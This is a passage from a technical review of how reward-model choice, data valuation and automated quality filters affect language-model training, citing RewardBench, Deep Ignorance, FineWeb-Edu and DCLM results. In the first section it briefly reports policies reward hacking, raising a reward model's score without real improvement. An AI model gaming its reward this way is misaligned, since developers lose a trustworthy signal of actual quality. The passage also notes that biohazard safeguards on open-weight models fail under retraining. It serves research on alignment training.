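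Variance predicted the gain less well in the three variations of the experiment. The correlation was 0.41 with Pythia 1B as the policy, 0.39 with a different stand-in for human judgement, and 0.26 when the policy's earlier fine-tuning used the same data as the reward models, which left the five trained models with similar variances. The combined measure did better in each, with correlations of 0.89, 0.73 and 0.29. Very low variance is therefore a useful warning sign, but variance is a poor way to choose between reward models that all have plenty of it.

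Reward models with high accuracy on UltraFeedback but low accuracy on the policy's own responses trained the policy poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Most benchmarks test reward models on responses from other models, so they can miss this problem.

### Four public reward models on six policies

Razin and colleagues then used four public reward models to train six policies with RLOO, a policy gradient method that compares each sampled response with others to the same prompt. The table shows the gain in true reward, averaged over three runs. The first row gives each reward model's score on the original RewardBench, a widely used accuracy benchmark.

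| Policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (RewardBench score) | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
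| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

Each of the three smaller policies had a different best reward model, as the third theorem allows. But GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, which had the highest benchmark score, was best for all three larger policies. A developer who followed the benchmark would have picked the best reward model for four of the six policies and lost 13 to 16% of the possible gain on the other two. Some of the leads are also small compared with the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.003 to 0.017.

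The clearest reversal came when the researchers repeated the test on the smaller policies with GRPO, another policy gradient method. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B was the worst reward model for Pythia 1B, with a gain of 0.067 compared with 0.131 for GRM-Gemma-2-2B, but it was still narrowly the best for Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. The four reward models were about equally good for the third policy, Llama 3.2 1B.

High reward variance didn't make up for poor accuracy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and the policies raised its scores quickly. When it was used to train Llama 3.2 3B, its score rose by 0.870, more than twice the rise with GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, but the gain in true reward was the smallest of the four reward models.

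### Picking answers and training on the same scores

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared two uses of a reward model on a larger scale. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones.

The first use was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one, without any further training. The researchers had Tulu 3 8B SFT, which had gone through only supervised fine-tuning, write 16 answers to each question from seven test sets. They had 113 reward models pick from the same answers. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average accuracy of their picks.

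This is good evidence that a reward model's ability to rank other models' responses carries over to answers from a new model. But all 16 answers to each question came from one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers also tried stronger models, but these answered correctly so often that choosing between their answers showed little about the reward models.

The second use was training with PPO, a policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Malik and colleagues started from the same Tulu 3 8B SFT model and trained it with 17 reward models. Before PPO, that model averaged 54.1 over nine test sets. The table shows results for four groups of reward models, with each PPO score taken from the best checkpoint.

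| Starting model and preference data of the reward model | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B; Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B; Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct; Tulu data, alone or with Skywork data | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
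| Tulu 3 8B; Tulu data with reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three reward models that started from Llama had the highest benchmark scores and picked the best answers, but training with them barely improved the policy. Only the reward models with reversed preferences gave worse training results. Lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting policy didn't close the gap. Among the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point range of benchmark scores made almost no difference to the result.

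Without the three deliberately bad reward models, the benchmark has a rank correlation of about 0.67 with best-of-16 accuracy and about −0.72 with PPO results. The negative figure depends on how many mismatched reward models the researchers included, so it isn't a general estimate, but it does show how misleading the benchmark can be when some candidates don't match the policy. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with other accuracy benchmarks.

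The mismatch that caused the problem was small. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B, so they share an architecture, a tokenizer and pretraining, and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues call this a difference in lineage, and it can matter even between models that most people would put in the same family. Reward models that started from Tulu's reinforcement learning version worked normally, even though the policy was the SFT version.

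The cause of the drop is unknown. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour responses from the model they started from, but didn't test whether this affects PPO. Poor ranking of the policy's initial answers probably isn't the cause, because the Llama-based reward models were the best at picking from the same policy's answers. These reward models may give those answers scores that are too close together, or they may misjudge the new kinds of response the policy writes as it changes. The paper doesn't report the reward variances, which would help distinguish these explanations.

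The smaller drop with Skywork data alone also has more than one possible explanation. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch in prompts, since PPO used prompts from the Tulu data. But the Tulu data also include responses written by Tulu 3 8B SFT itself, and Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that training a reward model on the policy's own responses can help.

### Why picking answers is easier than training

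The results support a distinction between using scores to pick among finished answers and using them to train a model. When a reward model picks from 16 answers, only the order of their scores matters. A reward model that scores two answers 0.9 and 0.1 would pick the same one as a reward model that scores them 0.52 and 0.48. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this kind of selection.

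When a reward model picks an answer, a mistake affects only that answer. In training, a mistake can lead the policy to write more bad responses of the same kind, which then receive the same mistaken reward. Training also depends on the distances between scores, and the policy's responses keep changing during training.

Choosing responses for a fine-tuning dataset is closer to best-of-N sampling than to PPO because the responses already exist, so a reward model's judgement of which ones are correct is fairly likely to carry over. But a particular model may not learn well from the chosen responses, as Qian and colleagues' experiments with mathematics solutions showed.

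### Reusing the recipe

Malik and colleagues advise developers to take the training data and settings of a high-scoring reward model and use them to train a model from the policy's own lineage, instead of using the high-scoring model itself.

Their results test this advice directly. Two of the Llama-based reward models were trained on the Tulu and Skywork data together, for one epoch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. The policies trained with them scored 54.5 and 55.8. A reward model that started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used the same data and settings scored at least 4 points lower on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it scored 60.4.

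The advice is based on one policy, and the researchers tested only reward models that shared its tokenizer because others are harder to use with PPO. Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that a shared lineage isn't always necessary. None of their four public reward models started from Pythia, yet all four improved both Pythia policies. For each of the four Llama policies, the best reward model started from a Llama model. This seems to support matching, but the two Llama-based reward models were also the two largest.

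A reward model's size may matter in its own right. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, used reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, and kept response lengths much more stable. The 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to encourage longer responses. A reward model's higher score on RewardBench didn't necessarily lead to a better ArenaHard result for the policy.

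### Later work on matching rewards to policies

More recent experiments confirm that judges with similar benchmark scores can have very different effects on the model being trained. *R-Align* (2026) compared Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, two language models that judge responses by writing out an assessment. They had similar accuracy on three benchmarks, but the average performance of a Qwen3-8B policy kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge and collapsed with RRM-32B. The reward rose steadily in both cases. Qwen3-14B is from the same model family as the policy, but one comparison can't establish that this was why it worked better.

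*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why the best reward model depends on the policy. A policy can get stuck on mediocre responses if it writes them much more often than excellent ones. Suppose its chances of writing an excellent, a mediocre and a bad response are 1%, 30% and 69%, and the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is −0.44. By the earlier rule, the push is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 on the excellent response and 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.37 on the mediocre one. At first, training favours the mediocre response about 26 times as strongly as the excellent one.

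If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, only the excellent response scores above average, and the policy moves straight towards it. The error lowers the reward model's accuracy but speeds up learning. It would help little if the policy already wrote the excellent response often. Shang and colleagues prove that without the error, the delay can be arbitrarily long, again under simplifying assumptions that include exact gradients.

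They observed a related effect when training Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. Giving partial credit for following one instruction could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both could teach it both. When the model started out about equally good at following both instructions, either kind of reward tended to work.

The researchers used these ideas to adapt accuracy to a particular policy. Their version doesn't penalise a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make such a response more common. They tested it by training four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, with 13 reward models each. The adapted measure usually predicted the gain in reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its rank correlation with the gain stayed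 below 0.4, and in some settings the correlations were negative.

No measure taken before training has yet proved reliable for choosing a reward model, so a short trial run with the actual policy may be more informative. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, build this kind of test into training. Their method starts with several reward models of unknown quality. It compares policies derived from them with the policy in training, and uses the win rates to decide which to learn from. They tested it on summarisation with T5, an older and smaller language model, so its value for current policies is uncertain.

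## The same data scored for different training goals

A data quality score can stop being useful when the training goal changes, even if the scoring model and the target model stay the same. The new goal can reverse the ranking of examples, whereas a change of scoring model usually weakens it. For instance, examples that improve a model's mathematics might also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests, so they could rank high for mathematics and low for safety.

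### How an influence score changes sign

In the influence formula, only the gradient of the test loss depends on the objective. The training example's gradient and the Hessian depend on the model and its training data, so they stay the same when the objective changes.

Suppose a model has only two parameters, and training on a certain example raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1. The example's effect is (2, −1). Raising the first parameter improves the model's capability, so the capability goal has the direction (1, 0). Raising the second makes the model safer, so the safety goal has the direction (0, 1). Without the Hessian, and with higher scores meaning more helpful examples, the two scores are:

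capability score = 2 × 1 + (−1) × 0 = 2

safety score = 2 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1

A developer would keep this example for the first goal and drop it for the second. Including the Hessian would change the pair (2, −1), but both goals would use the same new pair, so the example's two scores could still have opposite signs.

Most developers want both capability and safety. If capability gets a weight of w and safety gets 1 − w, the example's combined score is 2w − (1 − w), or 3w − 1. The score is positive only when w is greater than 1/3, and developers can't determine what w should be by measuring the data.

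An example's score can change sign between two goals even when the goals don't conflict. If the effects of training examples pointed evenly in all directions, the share of examples whose scores changed sign would equal the angle between the goals divided by 180 degrees. That would be half the examples for goals at right angles, like the two above, and a sixth for goals 30 degrees apart. The whole ranking would reverse only if the goals pointed in opposite directions.

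A difference in notation can also look like a reversal. For example, *ZOIF* (2026) keeps the minus sign in the influence formula, so it selects the examples with the smallest values.

### Similar safety goals

Rankings for closely related goals tend to agree. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) reports influence scores for 200 training examples on three sets of test prompts. Two sets contained only harmful prompts, and their rankings had a correlation of 0.862. They shared about 40 of their top 50 examples, compared with 12 or 13 expected by chance. The third set also included harmless prompts, and its ranking correlated less strongly with the other two, at 0.627 to 0.721.

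Paulo and colleagues also found that influence scores transferred reasonably well between different kinds of safety question, such as everyday personal advice and direct questions about harm. The scores worked about as well when calculated from only half of the test questions.

A safety score can leave out part of what a developer means by safety. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used 300 harmful prompts to calculate influence, but measured safety as the average of nine benchmarks, which also test for social bias and unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. A training example that teaches a model to refuse everything could score well on the harmful prompts and still lower the model's results on harmless ones.

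### Helpfulness and harmlessness

Some pairs of objectives tend to rank the same text in opposite orders. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) compared the scores that pairs of reward models gave to the same responses from one language model. In dialogue, where the objectives included helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the rank correlations were between about −0.35 and −0.66. A developer who kept the responses one reward model rated highest would therefore tend to keep those the other rated lowest. The correlations were weaker for summarisation, at about −0.19, where one objective was faithfulness to the source.

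Conflicts between datasets are harder to interpret because the prompts may differ too. HH-RLHF, a widely used collection of preference pairs, has separate helpfulness and harmlessness subsets. According to *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026), fewer than 1% of the prompts overlap, and no pair has opposite labels in the two subsets. If training on one subset lowers performance on the other, the cause could be the different prompts rather than contradictory judgements.

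Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, avoid this problem by scoring each pair separately for each objective. They show that the expected DPO gradient has a simple form:

expected gradient for objective k = (q − pₖ) × h

Here q is the probability, under the current policy, that the first response is preferred, and pₖ is the estimated probability that a judge of objective k would prefer it. The vector h is the same for every objective. Suppose q is 0.6, and the estimates are 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness. The multipliers on h are then −0.3 and 0.4. Because training moves against the gradient, training on the helpfulness label would move the policy towards the first response, and training on the harmlessness label would move it the opposite way along the same line.

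Their method chooses which labels to collect based on the size of this multiplier and how much h differs from earlier choices. They tested it on PKU-SafeRLHF, a helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, with a budget of 1,800 labels for every method. ActiveDPO and APO, the two comparison methods in the table, choose pairs without considering the objective. The figures are average rewards across both objectives.

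| Policy | Random | ActiveDPO | APO | Scored by objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 9.37 | 8.56 | 8.61 | 10.72 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8.27 | 5.46 | 7.87 | 8.71 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.42 | 9.31 | 8.98 | 9.66 |

Both competing methods did worse than random selection for all three policies. With Qwen, they raised harmlessness but lowered helpfulness, while scoring by objective improved both. On two other datasets, with four and five objectives, the results of all the methods were within a point of one another. The smaller gains are uncertain because the same reward models supplied the labels and scored the results, and the reported variation comes from repeated evaluation rather than repeated training.

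Between 50% and 60% of the PKU-SafeRLHF pairs that the method selected had conflicting labels. The method favours such pairs because a policy can't agree with both labels, so at least one multiplier stays large. The percentage therefore doesn't represent the whole pool. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered average reward in all nine combinations of policy and dataset, so discarding every example whose score changes sign would be a poor rule.

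A trade-off can persist even when the training data contain good answers for both goals. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compared agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, after different kinds of training. Their safety and helpfulness scores lay close to a downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). No kind of training clearly improved both, although the DPO data included responses from agents that scored highly on both. Such an agent might gather information and offer the user clear options before acting.

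### Entropy as a score for general and medical data

The *InstructDiff* experiments by Su and colleagues show that a simple selection rule can work for one purpose and fail for another. They used Llama 3 8B and 10,000 examples for each of three subjects. Each selection kept a tenth of the examples, or a fifth for code. The general score is the average win rate on two tests of open-ended answers, and the scores for the other two subjects are average accuracies.

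| Training data | General instructions | Medicine | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 47.87 | 39.6 |
| All 10,000 examples | 4.93 | 53.14 | 43.0 |
| Random selection | 3.81 | 46.76 | 40.8 |
| Lowest entropy | 6.98 | 37.74 | 42.7 |
| Highest entropy | 4.52 | 57.03 | 40.6 |
| Longest responses | 6.98 | 38.85 | 43.0 |
| Superfiltering | 7.35 | 38.29 | 39.4 |

Training on the examples where the model had the lowest entropy scored about 2.5 points higher than training on those where it had the highest on general instructions, but 19 points lower on medicine. Superfiltering, which uses a small model's difficulty scores to select data for a larger one, was the best of the methods compared with InstructDiff on general instructions. On medicine, it scored more than 8 points below random selection and left the model worse than before training.

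The same pattern holds across all 14 selection methods that the researchers compared with their own, not counting random selection. The methods' rankings on general and medical results have a correlation of about −0.82. Several of the methods measure similar things, so this is weaker evidence than 14 independent methods would provide. Still, a developer who picked a method from the general results would probably have chosen badly for medicine.

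Length may explain part of the reversal. Choosing the longest responses gave almost the same general and medical results as choosing those with the lowest entropy. Long, fluent answers could help a model win comparisons of open-ended responses without helping it answer medical exam questions.

The data changed along with the goal, because the general examples came from Alpaca and the medical ones from a set of medical questions. So the experiment shows that a selection rule can reverse, but not that any single example changed in value. InstructDiff's own score, which measures how entropy changes after a little training, did well on both subjects, at 7.47 and 56.42. The paper calls it the best method throughout, but choosing the examples with the highest entropy did slightly better on medicine.

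### Two preference datasets with different strengths

Malik and colleagues kept the datasets fixed and measured several skills. They trained reward models on the Tulu data (270,000 preference pairs), the Skywork data (80,000 pairs), or both. The table gives the range of RewardBench 2 scores for reward models built from five starting models: three versions of Tulu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Focus measures whether a reward model gives higher scores to answers that stay on the question.

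| Skill | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 69.1–75.4 | 60.2–63.2 | 73.3–76.4 |
| Safety | 78.4–86.7 | 83.6–92.0 | 79.8–89.8 |
| Focus | 71.3–76.2 | 83.4–93.7 | 81.4–90.7 |
| Average of all six skills | 62.0–69.4 | 64.5–70.5 | 68.2–73.3 |

For every starting model, Tulu data gave better factual accuracy, and Skywork data gave better safety and focus. The ranking of the two datasets therefore held across model families but changed with the training goal. Training on both always gave the best average, but Skywork alone was sometimes better for safety. With Qwen, for example, adding Tulu to Skywork lowered the safety score from 83.6 to 79.8.

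The datasets differ in size as well as content, and each score comes from the best of several training runs. The scores also measure reward models, not the policies developers would train with them. The PPO experiments showed that training with a high-scoring reward model can still produce a poor policy.

### Is a Shapley value arbitrary?

Developers can't avoid this dependence on goals by using Data Shapley. Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, argue that it lets subjective choices pass as objective values. Their criticism covers all semivalues, the family of methods that value an example by its average contribution to subsets of the other data. The argument has four premises:

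1. A semivalue needs a utility function, a rule that gives a number to the model trained on each possible subset.
2. The learning task does not determine this function. It requires a good model from the full dataset but leaves other choices open, such as how to treat subsets too small for normal training.
3. Reasonable utility functions can give the same example very different values.
4. Nothing in the semivalue method shows which of these functions is right.

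The paper concludes that the values are arbitrary. Someone who wants to favour particular contributors can also search through the reasonable utility functions for one that raises those contributors' share. The paper proves that this search often takes little more computation than calculating the values.

Switching from mean squared error to its square root can change how Data Shapley ranks training data, even though both measures put any set of models in the same order and a developer would choose the same best model with either one. This invented example with three pieces of data shows how.

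| Training data | Mean squared error | Square root |
|---|---|---|
| A | 64 | 8 |
| B | 81 | 9 |
| A and C | 16 | 4 |
| B and C | 4 | 2 |

With three pieces of data, the Shapley value of A minus that of B is half of A's advantage over B when each is used alone, plus half of its advantage when each is combined with C. With squared error, the difference is 17/2 − 12/2 = 2.5, so A is worth more, but with the square root it is 1/2 − 2/2 = −0.5, so B is worth more.

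Diehl and Wilson tested the third premise on five small prediction tasks, mostly medical or social. They varied how they treated small subsets, the scale of the errors, and the weight given to false positives relative to false negatives. On a credit dataset, changing only how they treated small subsets could change the median example's payment by about five times the average payment.

Some semivalues avoid some of these problems. Leave-one-out scores compare the full dataset with the dataset minus one example, so small subsets don't matter, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking. Data Banzhaf, which weights every subset equally, was also much less sensitive to the treatment of small subsets, but it was about as unstable as Data Shapley in the other two tests. Wang and Jia also found that leave-one-out rankings barely agreed between training runs.

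The choice of utility function may also have only a modest effect on filtering. When a filter dropped the lowest-valued tenth of the data, this choice changed which side of the cutoff an example fell on for only 2% to 5% of examples. If only two utility functions are compared, this means that 75% to 90% of the examples dropped under one were also dropped under the other.

The best reply is that developers can test their choice of training data. If two utility functions select different data, a developer can train the target model on each selection and compare the results on the intended task. This answers the fourth premise for a particular model and goal. It doesn't help someone dividing payments among contributors, because no experiment can establish what share is fair. It also doesn't support the idea that an example has one true value for every purpose.

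### Removing data to make a model safer

Toxic training text can make a model safer or less safe, depending on when the developer measures toxicity. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Olmo-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on mixtures of clean web text from C4 and text from the forum 4chan. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models on each mixture. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

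One of these was steering, which shifts the model's activations away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. The table compares training on clean data with training on a mixture containing 10% 4chan text. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary web text shows how much the treatment damaged the model's general ability.

| Treatment after pretraining | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% 4chan |
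|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.12 | 29.07 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.82 | 2.63 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan text was more toxic than the clean model before any treatment, but less toxic after every treatment. A developer who scored the text using the untreated model would have reason to remove it, while one who used the model after DPO would have reason to keep some of it.

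Li and colleagues suggest that training on more toxic text helps a model represent toxicity separately from other concepts, so later training can suppress it with less damage. Simple classifiers detected toxicity from the model's activations more accurately after it had trained on 4chan text, which supports this explanation. But toxicity under steering rose again when the 4chan share went above 10%, and the improvement from supervised fine-tuning was small. The models were also trained on only 20 to 26 billion tokens, so the best share could be quite different for a larger model.

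Removing text worked better when the aim was to keep a model from learning dangerous facts. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filter removed any document that contained at least two warning terms from a list compiled from scientific papers, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. A more selective version used a classifier in the final stage to keep harmless documents that the list had flagged, which reduced the share removed there from 9.36% to 4.96%.

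The main pretraining text came from DCLM, which its creators had already filtered for quality, so much of the text that O'Brien and colleagues removed had passed an ordinary quality filter. Removing it lowered the models' scores on questions about hazardous biology to about the level of guessing when the models had to judge each answer separately. The researchers found no overall loss of ability outside biology, so a developer could discard well-written scientific text with little effect on the other tasks they tested.

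Always picking the longest answer gave 46% accuracy on the original multiple-choice questions, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. Otherwise, a model that had learned little biology could have seemed knowledgeable.

The missing knowledge was also hard to restore, even with up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. By contrast, circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a finished model's processing of harmful material, quickly lost its effect even when the further training used harmless text. Resistance to further training matters for models with public parameters, because anyone can continue training them.

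Their different aims may explain why adding unwanted text helped Li and colleagues while removing it helped O'Brien and colleagues. A model that represents toxicity clearly can learn to avoid it, but a model that has learned hazardous facts may still output them after its safeguards fail. Li and colleagues did not test whether further training would undo their treatments, so their results don't show that adding toxic text is a good choice for a model with public parameters.

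O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models could still extract hazardous information from a passage supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking made this harder, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

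## Automated quality filters and what they remove from web data

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed text that its makers meant to exclude, but quality filters also remove text unintentionally. When a scoring model systematically underrates some kind of text, the filter drops that text from the dataset, and every model later trained on the dataset is trained without it.

### How a model's ratings become a dataset

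Penedo and colleagues created FineWeb-Edu by filtering FineWeb with a small classifier trained on Llama 3's ratings of 460,000 pages. All the rated pages came from a single 2024 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. An embedding model turns each page into a list of numbers, and the classifier, a linear regression, predicts Llama 3's rating from those numbers. The researchers fitted the classifier on 410,000 ratings and checked it on the other 50,000. Running it over all of FineWeb took 6,000 GPU-hours. They then rounded its scores to whole numbers and dropped every page below 3.

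Suppose Llama 3 rates one kind of page, such as car-repair advice on forums, a point too low, and such pages make up 0.1% of web text. The sample would then contain about 460 of them, enough for the regression to learn the mistake. FineWeb would contain about 15 billion tokens of these pages, and the filter would remove every page that deserved exactly 3, whereas random errors of the same size would remove only some of them.

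The scores depend on the prompt as well as the model. Penedo and colleagues prompted Llama to rate how useful a page would be for teaching children up to grade-school level, with the top score reserved for pages without "any non-educational or complex content". They chose this level to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as research abstracts. A low score therefore means that Llama rated the page as poorly suited to teaching at that level, but the page may still be accurate, well written and useful for training.

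Chance can also affect the results of filtering. In experiments with multilingual filters, *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that changing the random sample used to train the classifier affected the final language models more than changing the language model's seed did. A published dataset reflects one such sample, so everyone who uses the dataset shares that sample's effects.

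Later filters can only remove more of the documents that earlier filters left. *Edu-QuRating* kept documents that scored above the median for factual accuracy, lesson engagement and pedagogical structure. It calculated those medians over a dataset that Llama's ratings had already shaped. At most half of the documents in that dataset can score above all three medians, so the filter removed at least half of them.

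### Images of women in the data for DALL·E 2

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an early case of this problem. OpenAI wanted to remove violent and sexual images from the hundreds of millions of captioned pictures it had collected to train an image generator. It trained classifiers on a few hundred examples per category, added human labels for difficult images, and set the cut-offs to miss as few unwanted images as possible. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't break OpenAI's rules.

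To test the filters, the team trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered model produced almost only men. The filters used only the images, so the team counted keywords in the captions as an independent check. After filtering, "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" was 6% less frequent.

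If the two words had been equally common at first, the share for "woman" would have fallen only from 50% to about 48%. The pictures of chief executives changed much more than that. Word counts over all captions can therefore change little even when the filtered model changes a great deal on particular prompts.

OpenAI suggested two possible reasons why filtering removed more images of women. The original data might show women in more sexualised contexts, and the classifiers themselves might be biased. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* repeats both explanations for the later model. Caption counts can't distinguish between them, since either would have the same effect.

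The team corrected the imbalance by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, using equal numbers from each, and set:

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

Suppose a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs make up a third of what is left. A dog photo has a 0.6 probability of coming from the unfiltered set, so its weight is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. By the same calculation, a cat photo's weight is 0.75. Each dog counts twice as much as each cat, which restores the original balance.

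OpenAI deliberately used a weak classifier for this because it detects only broad categories, while a powerful one might have learned the filter's exact rule. After weighting, the changes in frequency for "man" and "woman" shrank to 1% each, in opposite directions. Fine-tuning the filtered model with these weights brought its images much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown the bias.

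### Whose writing a GPT-3-style filter preferred

Text filters can favour some authors over others. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter OpenAI described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that learns to tell reference texts (Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit) from random Common Crawl pages. A page's score is the estimated probability that it belongs with the reference texts.

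The researchers applied the quality filter to 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 US high schools, which let them compare the same kind of writing from different places. They matched 968 of the schools to census and school data and used a regression to predict each school's average score. Larger schools and schools in richer, more educated and more urban areas had higher scores.

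Each effect was modest. A 1-point rise in the average score, on a scale of 0 to 100, was associated with a 17-point rise in the percentage of adults with degrees, a 14-point rise in the urban share of the population, or a doubling of home values. Together, these effects predict a gap of about 11 points between a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and one in an entirely rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. But the regression explains only 14% of the variation between schools, and the sample included only schools that used one website template.

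Subject and style had larger effects on individual articles. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

The filter's scores also conflicted with other standards of quality. It gave similar scores to articles from factually reliable and unreliable news sites, and low scores to prizewinning poetry and plays. On 12,100 essays from an English exam, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' marks. The scores depended far more on the essay question, and essays about advertising scored highest. These results don't prove that the filter chose bad training data, because Gururangan and colleagues didn't train language models on the filtered text.

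### What filtering does for benchmark scores

Developers keep using these filters because they raise benchmark scores. Besides the gain on ARC, Penedo and colleagues found that training their 1.71-billion-parameter models on FineWeb-Edu raised accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 33% to 37%.

*DataComp-LM* tested filters at two sizes. Its DCLM dataset keeps the top 10% of web pages as scored by fastText, a fast classifier that works from words and short phrases. The team trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them random web pages and half examples of good text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5 (a collection of machine-written instructions and answers) and from popular posts in a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

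The project measured performance with an average over 22 tasks, adjusted so that random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100. At 1.4 billion parameters, the fastText filter raised the average from 27.5 to 30.2. Not every filter helped, since a classifier built on text embeddings scored 27.2. At 7 billion parameters, the choice of reference texts made a large difference:

| Reference texts for the classifier | Average over 22 tasks | MMLU |
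|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, popular web pages and books, as for GPT-3 | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia only | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| Popular web pages only | 34.7 | 25.0 |

Stricter filtering also raised the average, from 38.7 when keeping the top 20% to 41.0 when keeping the top 10%. Leaked test questions probably don't explain DCLM's results on MMLU, because removing the overlapping questions the team could find didn't lower the score.

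In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Béthune and colleagues (2025) examined why this kind of classifier works. They trained 350-million-parameter models on web pages selected by increasingly strict filters. Accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose as the filters became stricter, but with most sets of reference texts used to define quality, the strictest filters made models worse at predicting those texts. The selected pages were therefore useful even though they didn't closely resemble the reference texts.

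The reason is that an ideal classifier of this kind ranks a page by a ratio:

ratio = probability of the page among reference texts / probability among ordinary web pages

Suppose page A has a probability of 2 in a million among both the reference texts and ordinary pages, while page B has a probability of 1 in a million among the reference texts and 0.1 in a million among ordinary pages. Page A is twice as typical of the reference texts, but the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 for page A and 10 for page B. Page B ranks higher because it is much less typical of ordinary pages. Ranking by this ratio removes a lot of junk, but it also counts against good writing that resembles everyday web text.

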